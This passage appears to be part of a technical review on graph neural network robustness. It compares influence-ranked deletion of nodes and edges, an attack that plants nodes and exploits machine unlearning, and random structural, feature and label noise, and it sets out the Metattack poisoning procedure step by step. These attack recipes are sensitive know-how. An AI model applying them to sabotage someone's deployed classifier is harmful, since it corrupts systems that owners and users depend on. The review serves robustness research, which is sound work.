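A shortage of labels in one class is a more likely explanation. The two steepest drops are on Cora at a 10% budget, which could leave a class with 6 labels, and on Citeseer at 15%, which could leave a class with 2. PubMed loses the least, and none of its classes can fall below 11 labels.

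An average class in Cora holds a seventh of the papers, so misclassifying every paper in one would lower accuracy from 81.1% by about 11.6 points. Accuracy fell by 23.2 points, so the attack must have hit a class about twice the average size or damaged more than one. Citeseer has six classes, and misclassifying every paper in an average one would lower accuracy by about 11.7 points, compared with the actual drop of 14.

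An influence ranking could well concentrate deletions in a large class. The training set has 20 labels for every class, but a large class has more validation nodes if those nodes roughly follow the real class sizes. Deleting any label of that class makes the model less likely to predict it, which raises the loss on many validation nodes. All 20 of its labels would then tend to rank high, and because the method adds up separate influences, nothing in it spreads the deletions across classes.

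Neither baseline tests whether the choice of individual nodes matters once the attacker has chosen a class. A control that deleted 14 or 21 labelled nodes at random from one class, moving on to a second class if the first ran out, would answer this. If it did as much damage as deleting nodes by influence ranking, the attacker would only need to know which class to target, and the choice of individual nodes would hardly matter.

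### Deleting chosen edges

Chen and colleagues ran a similar attack on edges, with budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of all edges. They compared it with three published attacks, which they restricted to deleting edges. Under this restriction, DICE only deletes edges between nodes of the same class. GraphPoison was designed to corrupt node embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each node's position in the graph. MetaAttack follows the gradient through the training process to work out how each edge affects the result. It ran out of memory on PubMed.

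| Graph (accuracy before deletion) | Edges deleted | DICE | GraphPoison | MetaAttack | Highest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (81.1%) | 1% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| | 3% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| | 5% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| Citeseer (70.1%) | 1% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| | 3% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 67.4% |
| | 5% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
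| PubMed (79.8%) | 1% | 79.4% | 79.4% | – | 69.3% |
| | 3% | 79.7% | 79.7% | – | 65.2% |
| | 5% | 79.1% | 79.1% | – | 64.1% |

The table has no purely random baseline. DICE is the closest to one, since it picks its same-class edges at random, and it never does more than 1.2 points of damage. At a 5% budget, the influence ranking does 5.1 to 15 points more damage than DICE, but only 0.5 points more than MetaAttack on Cora and 0.7 more on Citeseer.

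PubMed is the hardest graph to damage by deleting labelled nodes but the easiest to damage by deleting edges, partly because of the budgets. A 1% budget lets an attacker delete 443 of PubMed's edges. If labelled nodes have as many edges as the average node, PubMed's 60 have only about 270 in total, so the attacker could disconnect all of them from the graph without using the whole budget. On Cora, 1% is 54 edges, and the 140 labelled nodes have about 560.

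The influence formula steers the attack in that direction, because an edge gets a score only if deleting it changes the representation of some labelled node. This too is an inference, since Chen and colleagues don't report which edges the attack removed.

The edge results need some caution, because this kind of attack lowered accuracy by less than half a point when Heo and colleagues reran it. That large a gap between the two groups' results also makes the exact size of the node-deletion results less certain, since they come from the same surrogate and the same kind of ranking.

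### Deleting unlabelled nodes

Most nodes in these graphs have no label. The test above doesn't cover them, but the node-dropping experiments by Chi and colleagues do. Their valuation method, PC-Winter, differs from an ordinary Shapley value in how it divides up the training graph and in the orders in which it adds the pieces.

For every labelled node, PC-Winter draws a tree. The labelled node is at the root, its neighbours are one level down, and their neighbours are below them. This is the set of routes by which features reach the labelled node in a two-layer GNN. A node that can reach several labelled nodes, or the same one by several routes, appears several times. Each appearance $p$ gets its own value:

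$$\psi_p = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\pi \in \Omega}\big[U(P_p^\pi \cup \{p\}) - U(P_p^\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order in which the pieces are added, $P_p^\pi$ is the set of pieces added before $p$ in that order, and $U$ is the validation accuracy of a model trained on the pieces added so far. A node's value is the sum of the values of all its appearances.

The set $\Omega$ contains only orders that obey two rules. The first is that a piece may enter only after the piece that passes its message on. Suppose paper N is linked to M, and M to the labelled paper L. N's features reach L only through M, so adding N before M would make N look worthless. The second rule keeps each branch of a tree together, so that everything feeding into one labelled node enters before the next tree begins. When Chi and colleagues dropped either rule, the values were less useful for finding damaging deletions on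 all six graphs.

The experiments compared PC-Winter with four other rankings: random, degree, leave-one-out and Data Shapley, which applies the ordinary Shapley value. Deleting unlabelled nodes in PC-Winter's order reduced accuracy the most on every graph, with Data Shapley generally second. For labelled nodes, the two reduced accuracy by about the same amount on Cora, Citeseer and a co-authorship network of physicists, while PC-Winter reduced it more on PubMed and on a network of photography products sold by Amazon.

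Chi and colleagues plotted these results as curves and gave no table, so the exact gap between chosen and random deletion is unknown. Every ranking starts from the complete graph and ends with all the unlabelled nodes deleted, so the curves must meet at both ends and can differ only in between. Once all those nodes are gone, the model has the same accuracy as a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that ignores links.

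Random deletion removes both helpful and harmful nodes, and their effects partly cancel. PC-Winter ranks the harmful nodes last, so accuracy recovers late in the deletion, when those nodes are removed. An attacker working down the ranking can therefore delete too many nodes and undo some of the damage.

The budgets are much larger than in the test on labelled nodes, where deleting 7 nodes lowered the score of Chen and colleagues' model by 6.4 points. Chi and colleagues' training graph for Cora excludes the validation and test nodes, which leaves 1,208 nodes, of which 1,068 are unlabelled. The damage was clearest in a range that starts at 10 per cent of the unlabelled nodes, which could be as many as 107 nodes.

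The influence ranking almost certainly doesn't find the most damaging deletion possible. There are about 180 billion ways to pick 7 nodes out of 140, and influence functions only approximate leave-one-out, which PC-Winter and Data Shapley both beat. That comparison is a little unfair to influence functions, however. Chi and colleagues' leave-one-out measured accuracy on the validation nodes, and removing one node often changes no prediction, so many nodes tie. Chen and colleagues estimated the change in loss, which can separate such nodes.

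### Deleting the best-connected nodes

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that deleting the best-connected nodes is a poor way to damage a GNN, although it is the classic way to break apart a network with hubs. On Cora, deleting nodes by degree does at most 1.6 points more damage than deleting them at random, and on PubMed the two do equal damage.

*GraphToxin* (Song and Palanisamy, 2025) provides a second, incidental comparison. The paper presents a privacy attack that tries to reconstruct a deleted node, its links and its neighbours' features from the difference between a model before and after the deletion. Song and Palanisamy argue that researchers should test such attacks on the highest-degree nodes as well as random ones, since attackers are more interested in celebrities than in ordinary users. To check that the deletions worked as intended, they reported the accuracy of models retrained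 from scratch after each type of deletion.

They deleted one training node at a time, retrained the model, and averaged the results, once over a random 10% of the training nodes and once over the 10% with the most links. They tested GCN, SGC and GraphSAGE, which gathers information from a random sample of each node's neighbours. In each cell below, the first figure is for the random nodes and the second is for those with the most links. Photo is the Amazon product network.

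| | GCN | GraphSAGE | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.05% / 79.99% | 80.99% / 80.77% | 80.42% / 80.24% |
| PubMed | 77.78% / 77.93% | 75.53% / 74.80% | 77.92% / 77.78% |
| Photo | 91.09% / 91.03% | 89.22% / 89.86% | 91.14% / 91.40% |

The largest accuracy gap between deleting a well-connected node and deleting a random one is 0.73 points, and in three of the nine cases the model did better after losing the well-connected node. Song and Palanisamy conclude that deleting high-degree nodes degrades the models more, but the table is weak evidence for that. Retraining alone seems to change accuracy by more than these gaps. For example, on Photo, the GCN gained a point over the original model after losing one random node out of 160.

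When several nodes were deleted from Cora at once, choosing well-connected ones made no clear difference. The GCN's accuracy was 80.22% after losing 5 random nodes and 80.30% after losing 5 well-connected ones. For 10 nodes, the figures were 79.98% and 80.44%. Each figure is an average over five separate sets of nodes. The well-connected sets came from the top 25 and top 50 nodes by degree, so most of them did not contain the largest hubs.

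Song and Palanisamy also measured how much deleting a node changed the model's output probabilities for the nodes around it. The effect faded quickly with distance. Among direct neighbours, the average change was consistently larger after deleting a random node than after deleting a high-degree one. That fits the low weight a GCN gives each of a hub's links. The changes were also larger when most of the deleted node's neighbours had different labels from its own.

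Degree also doesn't reflect a node's label or how well the model already fits the node. A labelled hub in the middle of a well-represented topic may add nothing beyond what the other 19 labels in its class provide.

### Who could delete the nodes?

Chen and colleagues' attack assumes that the attacker can delete any labelled node. An employee with access to the training data or a company that supplies it could do this, but an outsider usually can't. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Attack by Unlearning* that members of a social network can ask for the deletion of accounts they control, but not of a celebrity's account.

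This restriction matters because nodes differ so much in influence. An outsider who owns or has hijacked a handful of ordinary accounts can choose only among those, which may not include any of the top-ranked nodes. With so few to choose from, the damage is likely to be closer to that of random deletion.

An attacker can get around the restriction by creating the nodes first. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, and a company that has trained a model on the data may also have to remove its influence from the model. Retraining for every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model's weights to come close to the result of retraining, though never exactly. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker adds nodes to the graph, waits for the company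 to train on them, and then requests their deletion, so that the adjustment itself ruins the model.

### Planting nodes and asking for their removal

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can see the graph's features and links, and can add a limited number of nodes with features, labels and links of their choice. All the planted nodes join the training set, as they might on a platform where users describe themselves. The attacker can't see the model's weights or outputs, and knows only that the model is a GNN whose owner uses some form of unlearning.

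The attack is meant to produce a model that works normally while the planted nodes are in place, fails once the owner unlearns them, and keeps working when the owner unlearns somebody else's data.

Planning this requires a guess at how the owner's unlearning works. Zhang and colleagues assume that it lowers the loss on the labelled nodes that stay, $L_{\text{keep}}$, while raising the loss on the nodes to be forgotten, $L_{\text{planted}}$. They approximate the whole procedure by a single step:

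$$\theta_{\text{un}} \approx \theta_{\text{inj}} - \eta\big(\nabla L_{\text{keep}} - \gamma\nabla L_{\text{planted}}\big)$$

The weights trained with the planted nodes are $\theta_{\text{inj}}$, and those after unlearning are $\theta_{\text{un}}$. The constant $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the procedure pushes the model to forget. If the step is small, the loss $L_U$ on the unlabelled nodes changes by about

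$$\eta\big(\gamma\,\nabla L_U^\top\nabla L_{\text{planted}} - \nabla L_U^\top\nabla L_{\text{keep}}\big)$$

The first product is large when the weight changes that make the model worse on the planted nodes also make it worse on the genuine ones. The attacker therefore wants to plant nodes that the model can't forget without also losing knowledge that helps it with the genuine ones. The second product usually reduces the damage, because fitting the remaining labelled nodes tends to improve the model on the unlabelled ones.

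The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, so they train a surrogate GNN and use its predictions. They then adjust the planted nodes' features and links step by step to increase the damage after unlearning. During this search a link can have any strength between 0 and 1, and at the end each planted node keeps only its few strongest links. A penalty in the objective discourages designs that would also break the model when the owner unlearns genuine nodes.

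Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a two-layer GCN, using 90% of the nodes for training and the rest for testing. They planted nodes equal to 5% of the graph (135 on Cora) and allowed each five links. After training, they unlearned the planted nodes with one of three published methods. GIF and CEU use influence functions to estimate the correction to the weights, while gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the deleted nodes. As one baseline, they planted nodes with random features. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning, averaged over five runs.

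| Unlearning method | Planted nodes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | Random | 83.2% → 84.4% | 72.0% → 73.6% | 82.7% → 77.8% |
| | Designed | 81.6% → 61.0% | 73.8% → 20.7% | 83.5% → 24.4% |
| CEU | Random | 81.0% → 82.4% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 79.5% → 38.5% |
| | Designed | 79.0% → 58.0% | 72.7% → 22.8% | 81.0% → 21.5% |
| Gradient ascent | Random | 83.0% → 51.7% | 71.7% → 46.1% | 82.8% → 70.4% |
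| | Designed | 82.6% → 47.9% | 73.5% → 41.4% | 82.8% → 68.0% |

With GIF, deleting designed nodes does much more damage than deleting random ones. On Citeseer, accuracy after unlearning is 53 points lower with designed nodes than with random ones. On PubMed, which has three classes, accuracy with designed nodes falls below the one in three expected from guessing, although results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points.

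With gradient ascent, most of the damage comes from the unlearning method rather than the design of the planted nodes. Unlearning random planted nodes lowers accuracy by 31 points on Cora and 26 on Citeseer, and unlearning designed ones lowers it by only another 2 to 5 points. CEU on PubMed is similar, with a loss of 41 points from random nodes.

Removing the planted nodes restores the graph to exactly what it was before the attack, with no genuine records or labels missing, so retraining from scratch would give the owner a clean model again. In Chen and colleagues' test, deleting genuine nodes removed information the model needed, and the damage appeared when the model was retrained from scratch. Class erasure plays no part in Zhang and colleagues' results, since their attack removes no genuine labels.

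This attack also differs from ordinary poisoning with added nodes, which is meant to damage the model as soon as it trains on them. Here the model should appear to work normally until the deletion request arrives. That holds better on some graphs than on others. Under GIF's training setup, accuracy with the designed nodes in place was 73.8% on Citeseer, compared with 73.6% for a clean model, but on Cora it was 81.6%, compared with 85.0%. An owner who tracked accuracy might notice the drop on Cora.

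The penalty for harming other requests works well. Without it, unlearning a random genuine node from the Citeseer model lowered its score from 73.8% to 65.2%. With it, the score stayed at 72.9%, and unlearning the planted nodes still did as much damage.

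## How much random corruption can a graph neural network absorb?

Deleting data at random usually lowers a GNN's accuracy only slightly until a large part of the graph is gone. Adding random edges or wrong labels lowers accuracy sooner than removing edges or labels does, because false information does more harm than missing information. The amount of corruption a GNN can absorb varies widely between graphs, depending mainly on how many neighbours each node has and how often those neighbours share its label.

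Some tests of random corruption resemble evasion rather than poisoning. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026), for example, removes edges or adds noise to the features only after training. A model trained on corrupted data can partly adapt to the corruption, but it can also learn the errors.

### Missing nodes and missing edges

Deleting nodes at random also removes edges. If each node disappears with probability $p$, an edge survives only if both its ends do, which happens with probability $(1-p)^2$. Deleting 10% of the nodes therefore leaves 81% of the edges.

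The remaining nodes keep more of their neighbours than that figure suggests. A surviving node with $d$ neighbours keeps each one with probability $1-p$, so after a 10% deletion it keeps 90% of them on average. It loses all of them with probability $p^d$.

| Nodes deleted | Edges left | Node with 1 neighbour loses it | Node with 2 loses both | Node with 4 loses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
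| 30% | 49% | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

This fits the small effect of random deletion in Chen and colleagues' test. Some experiments make the task easier than real data loss would. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) cuts every edge of 10% to 70% of the nodes, but discards any network that becomes disconnected and generates a new one. That rule probably excludes many of the hardest cases.

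*Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) tested edge deletion on artificial graphs designed so that the edges would help. Each graph has 32 nodes in two groups of 16, with an edge between every pair in the same group and none between the groups. Each node has one number, and the model must identify the "active" group, whose numbers come from a slightly different distribution. The two distributions overlap by about 90%, so one node's number is very weak evidence. This is graph classification, where the whole graph gets one label, so the results may not carry over to node classification.

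Accuracy held steady until 30% of the edges were removed, for both a GCN and GATv2, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With 70% removed, the GCN was less accurate than a network that ignores edges, while GATv2 was still slightly more accurate than that network with 90% removed. Coşkun and colleagues attribute this tolerance to short paths. Even after many deletions, most nodes in a group could still reach one another within three edges, the distance their three-layer models cover.

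Isolating nodes did much more harm than removing edges at random. Cutting all the edges of two nodes made the GCN perform worse than the network that ignores edges. Even if that meant two nodes in each group, it removed only 58 of the 240 edges (24%), and the same model had withstood losing 30% at random. An isolated node has no neighbours left, whereas most nodes keep some when edges are removed at random. Isolation isn't quite the same as deletion, because the isolated nodes' own numbers still reached the final classifier.

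A model can also tolerate missing edges because it never made much use of them. Coşkun and colleagues tested two published GNNs that classify cancers using a network of interacting genes and proteins. Removing every edge barely changed the results, and the largest drop was 1.4%. Logistic regression, which ignores the network, did better than both GNNs in almost every setting. Comparing a GNN with a model like this helps distinguish robustness to missing edges from a failure to use the graph.

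Results on standard graphs show how much the number of neighbours matters. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) reports 57.0% accuracy for a GCN and 59.5% for a graph attention network (GAT) on Citeseer with half the edges removed. GCNs in the studies described earlier scored about 70% on the intact graph, though differences in setup make the size of the drop uncertain. *Graph Hopfield Networks* (2026) reports a smaller drop on the Amazon Photo network, from 94.4% to 93.7% with half the edges removed. Its model is a GNN that also stores typical feature patterns, but a version without them was about as robust to missing edges.

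The average node has fewer than three neighbours in Citeseer and about 31 in Photo. If each edge disappears with probability one half, a node with three neighbours has a one in eight chance of losing them all. For a node with 31, the chance is less than one in a billion.

### Why a false neighbour is worse than a missing one

Suppose there are two classes, and each neighbour taken alone points to the right class 80% of the time. A majority vote of five independent neighbours is right 94% of the time. Removing two of them lowers that to 90%. Adding two neighbours from the other class instead, each of which points to the right class only 20% of the time, lowers it from 94% to 81%.

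Linked nodes also carry overlapping information. Two papers on the same topic share many words, so losing one removes less information than losing an independent source would. That helps explain why Chi and colleagues could match the full graph's accuracy with 8% of Cora's training edges, although they chose those edges for their value rather than at random.

This redundancy depends on homophily. If most of a node's neighbours belong to other classes, averaging mixes in misleading features even when the graph is uncorrupted. On Cornell, a graph with low homophily, most of the ordinary GNNs in the same edge-removal test scored below 35% after half the edges were removed. GNNs that average over neighbours are poorly suited to such graphs anyway, so the missing edges may not be the main cause of the low scores.

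### Random extra edges

Random edges mostly join nodes of different classes. In *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding*, Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz (2022) added random edges to the largest connected component of Cora before training a GCN, and averaged its accuracy over five runs.

| Edges added, as a share of the originals | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
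| GCN accuracy | 82.9% | 79.4% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 70.7% |

Doubling the number of edges lowers accuracy by about 12 points. Accuracy falls gradually, and the first 20% of added edges does more harm than any later step. On Citeseer, the same change lowered the GCN's accuracy from 72.4% to about 64%.

Randomly added edges hurt because they often join nodes of different classes. Suppose a graph has seven classes of equal size and 80% of its original edges join nodes of the same class. Only about one random edge in seven does, so doubling the number of edges at random lowers the same-class share from 80% to 47%. Deleting half the edges at random leaves it at about 80%. *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found the same pattern with a method that repairs the graph for a GCN. As the share of added edges rose, homophily and accuracy fell together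 on every dataset. Deletion reduced both more slowly.

In the artificial graphs of Coşkun and colleagues, accuracy held with up to 40% more edges, even though every added edge joined a node in one group to a node in the other. At 40%, the average node had 15 true neighbours and 6 false ones. Accuracy dropped sharply once the added edges reached 50%, and from 80% every training run ended near the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Coşkun and colleagues attribute the drop to over-smoothing, in which nodes average over so much of the graph that their representations become nearly identical.

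The GCN on Cora had already lost 6 points at 40% corruption. One likely reason is that the average node in Cora has only about four neighbours, so some nodes end up with more false neighbours than true ones by chance. Another is that the artificial task combines evidence from all 32 nodes into a single answer, whereas Cora requires a separate answer for each node.

An early study, Fox and Rajamanickam's *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (2019), found far less tolerance. They attached 333 small house-shaped groups of nodes to a ring, which gave 2,664 nodes and 3,996 edges. Each node's label was its position in this structure, and its only feature was its number of edges. Their GNN, a graph isomorphism network (GIN), classified the clean graph almost perfectly. They then added random edges and retrained it. With 25% more edges, its F1 score, averaged equally over all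 classes, fell below 50%.

The labels in that graph depend on the exact pattern of links, so other neighbours can't make up for a false edge. The average node has three links. With 999 random edges added, roughly 47% of nodes gain no new link, but the chance that a node and its three neighbours all gain none is only about 5%. With 15% more edges, adding labels raised the score only until each class had 64 to 128 of them, when it levelled off at 70–72%. Cora tolerates corruption better because its word features still indicate a paper's topic when some of the links are wrong.

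Features can also help a model identify false edges. In *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023) compared models trained on graphs with 20% to 100% more edges. Ordinary GNNs degraded significantly on Cora and Citeseer, while several defences stayed fairly stable. One of these, SimP-GCN, is designed to preserve the similarity between nodes' features. It fell well behind the best defences on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs whose nodes have no features.

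Swapping an edge removes a true link and creates a false one. Zhang and Pei (2021), in *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises*, found that swaps generally hurt more than deletions or additions on Cora and Citeseer. One type of noise they tested was not fully random, since it began with the best-connected nodes. *Stacked Graph Filter* (2020) swapped up to 90% of edges. Models that could adjust their reliance on the graph still did at least as well as a network using features alone, but SGC, which always averages over neighbours, was less robust.

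### Noisy features

Experimenters corrupt features in several ways. They add random numbers to every entry, set some entries to zero (masking), or shuffle the features. Averaging works best against added noise. If every node's feature has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a node and its $d$ neighbours has an error with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{d+1}$$

Averaging a node's features with those of four neighbours reduces the typical size of the error to 45% of its original value, and with 31 neighbours it falls to 18%. These figures are for one layer with equal weights, and a second layer averages again. Averaging preserves the useful part of the features only if the neighbours resemble the node, so homophily matters here too.

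Noise did almost no damage on Photo, where the average node has about 31 neighbours. At 50% corruption, the same Graph Hopfield model scored 93.9% with noisy features and 89.4% with masked ones, compared with 94.4% on clean data. The gap may arise because random noise tends to cancel out in an average, whereas masking shrinks every affected feature in the same direction.

*DHG-Bench* (2025) reports the opposite order for models on hypergraphs, where one edge can join more than two nodes. Noise generally did more harm than masking at the same stated level. Accuracy fell sharply at low noise levels and then levelled off, while masking had little effect at low rates and much more at high ones. But 50% noise and 50% masking aren't equivalent amounts of corruption, so neither result shows which kind is worse.

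The same problem affects Cora, where nearly all the feature entries are zero. Masking half of them mostly replaces zeros with zeros, while flipping 5% of them at random would give each paper about 70 words it doesn't contain. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) argues that a fair test of missing features needs a few meaningful features per node, most of them filled in, and a task where the features and the graph both contribute. If the graph alone is enough for the task, a model will appear to tolerate any loss of features.

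On many graphs the features matter more than the links. *DHG-Bench* found that most hypergraph models withstood random changes to the structure very well but were considerably more vulnerable to changes in the features. In *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025), GNNs on some datasets were far more accurate when the graph was completely random than when the features were shuffled between nodes. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (2025) shuffled the features within each node, for half or all of the nodes. GNNs lost more accuracy than probabilistic graphical models, an older family of statistical models that rely less on features.

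### Flipped labels

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built *NoisyGL*, a benchmark for random label errors on eight graphs. They flipped each training and validation label with a fixed probability, trained the models on the result, and tested them on clean labels. Under uniform noise, a flipped label is equally likely to become any other class. Under pair noise, all flipped labels from a given class become the same wrong class, as when an annotator regularly mistakes one topic for another. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora, averaged over ten runs.

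| Probability of a flip | Uniform noise | Pair noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| 20% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| 30% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| 40% | 67.9% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 44.2% |

At 50% uniform noise, a class with 20 labeled nodes keeps about 10 correct labels, and the other 10 are scattered over six wrong classes. The correct label is still by far the most common, but the model has few correct examples to learn from. At 50% pair noise, the wrong labels all go to one class, so the correct label and that wrong label are equally common. A model that could only guess between those two would get about half its usual accuracy, and the accuracy of 44.2% is close to that.

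A wrong label seems to do much more harm than a missing one. Randomly deleting 21 of Cora's 140 labelled nodes lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' GCN by less than a point. In *NoisyGL*, flipping 10% of the labels, about 14 of them, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and flipping 20% lowered it by 4.7. The comparison isn't exact, because *NoisyGL* also corrupted the validation labels.

With so few labels, the result also depends on which ones flip. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points with clean labels and 4.4 points with 30% uniform noise. Some random draws are therefore much worse than the average, which matters if an attacker can choose which labels to flip.

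A wrong label tends to do less harm when nodes have many neighbours. At 30% uniform noise on Cora, the GCN correctly classified 80.8% of the unlabelled nodes next to a correctly labelled node, 72.0% of those with no labelled neighbour, and 51.6% of those next to a wrongly labelled one. On Photo, a denser graph, the figures were 92.2%, 89.8% and 87.0%. Wang and colleagues explain that a node in a dense graph usually has many labelled neighbours, so the correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. Adding links can therefore help on a sparse graph. NRGNN, which adds links, correctly classified 78.8% of Cora's nodes next to a wrong label.

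### Errors that spread together

Nearly all these tests draw each error independently, and averaging depends on that independence. Real errors are often connected. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) gives the example of a user who creates a fake profile. The false features can attract links from the wrong people, and both can then lead to a wrong label. A neighbour's evidence can't correct the mistake if both come from the same source.

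Connected errors can do damage quickly. When Coşkun and colleagues detached nodes from one group in their artificial graphs and linked them to the other, the GCN did worse than the network without edges after only three nodes. Label errors may also depend on the individual record, since annotators are more likely to mislabel an ambiguous paper than a typical one. *NoisyGL* doesn't cover this case, but *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) benchmarks it. Tests with independent errors therefore probably overstate how much corruption a network can tolerate in real data.

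### Deleting at random on purpose

Random deletion can also improve a model when it happens during training. DropEdge, a method from 2019, removes a new random set of edges in each pass through the training data. DropNode removes random nodes or, in some versions, only their features.

DropEdge helps because it removes a different random set of edges in each training epoch. A GCN on Cora has far fewer labelled examples than features, so it can easily fit accidental details of a few neighbourhoods. Since the labels stay the same as the edges change, weights that rely on one neighbour do badly whenever that neighbour is missing, and training favours patterns that many neighbours share.

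Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, show that dropping edges amounts to adding noise to the first layer's representations. If $\Delta_A$ holds the changes to the table of edges $A$, then before the nonlinear step

$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW$$

The second term is the noise. It changes in every pass, so the model can't learn to rely on it.

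Poisoning by random deletion removes the same edges for all of training, so the model can overfit to chance patterns in the edges that remain. DropEdge removes a new random set of edges in each training pass. If each pass drops 20% of the edges, every edge is still present in about 160 of 200 passes, and the finished model can use the complete graph to make its predictions.

Fox and Rajamanickam tried a related approach, training their model on extra copies of the graph, each with different random edges added. This raised the median F1 score by up to 59% of its previous value, but much of that gain may come from the extra labels, because each copy supplied 2,664 labelled nodes, compared with 20 per class in the original training set.

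Yang and colleagues describe the gain in robustness from dropping edges as slight. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) concludes that DropEdge alone isn't enough to make a GCN robust to missing edges. It proposes adding a block of trainable weights to the GCN to make its representations more consistent when edges disappear. With random edges removed at test time, this version significantly outperformed both DropEdge and a standard GCN in 56 of 60 cases.

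## How do planned changes to edges, features and labels compare with random ones?

Planned changes do much more damage than the same number of random ones. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) let several attacks change up to 5% of a graph's edges, then trained a GCN from scratch on each altered graph, with labels on a tenth of the nodes. The table gives the GCN's average accuracy over ten training runs.

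| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Random | 81.8% | 71.7% | 91.7% | 84.9% |
| DICE | 82.4% | 71.6% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Metattack | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

Random changes lower performance by 0.5 to 3.5 points, while MetaDist, Peng and Xu's own attack, lowers it by 12 to 27. DICE chooses changes at random but uses every label, so it shows how much of the gap comes from label information alone. The attacks in the last three rows optimise each change.

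### Training inside the attack

Under the poisoning formula given earlier, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to choose which edges to change, and the inner one is the owner's training of the model on the changed graph. Below, $A$ is the table of edges and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, measured after training.

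An attacker can't test every possible set of edge changes. The Citeseer graph in these experiments has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges, so a 5% budget allows 187 changes among 2.2 million pairs of nodes. The number of possible sets has more than 800 digits, and testing each set would require a separate training run. Edges are also either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually.

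The attacker also doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so can't compute the model's loss on them. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tried two substitutes. The first is to raise the loss on the labelled training nodes, reasoning that a model that can't fit those will rarely do well elsewhere. The second is to train a surrogate on the clean graph, treat its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true, and raise the loss on those nodes. The second usually worked better, and "Metattack" here refers to that version.

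### Metattack, step by step

Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training and can tune based on the trained model's performance. Its surrogate model is a two-layer SGC.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and record its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start from new random weights and train the surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph.
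3. Work out how the attack loss after those 100 steps would respond to a small change in the strength of each possible link.
4. Flip the one edge with the highest score, adding it if it is absent and deleting it if it is present.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is the heart of it. If each training step is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$, the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on the graph through every step before them. The response to the link between $u$ and $v$ therefore has two parts:

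$$g_{uv} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA_{uv}}$$

The first part is the effect of changing the input to a trained model. The second is the effect through training, and computing it requires backpropagating through all 100 training steps. The score is $(1 - 2A_{uv})\,g_{uv}$. The factor $(1 - 2A_{uv})$ is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one, because adding an edge raises $A_{uv}$ and deleting one lowers it.

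Zügner and Günnemann added two restrictions to make the attack hard to notice. The attack may not leave any node without links, and it may change the distribution of link counts across the graph only slightly. On Citeseer, dropping the restriction on link counts made little difference to the damage.

Metattack is computationally demanding because it rescores every pair of nodes after each flip, and Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics processor. For PubMed, which is about that size, they used a less demanding approximation. With 5% of edges changed, it raised the GCN's error rate from 13.8% to only 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE.

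### Worse than ignoring the graph

On smaller graphs, the full method does much more damage. The table gives the GCN's error rate, averaged over five choices of labelled nodes, with ten training runs for each.

| Graph (error before) | Edges changed | DICE | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (16.6%) | 1% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| | 5% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| | 10% | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| Citeseer (28.5%) | 1% | 28.4% | 29.2% |
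| | 5% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
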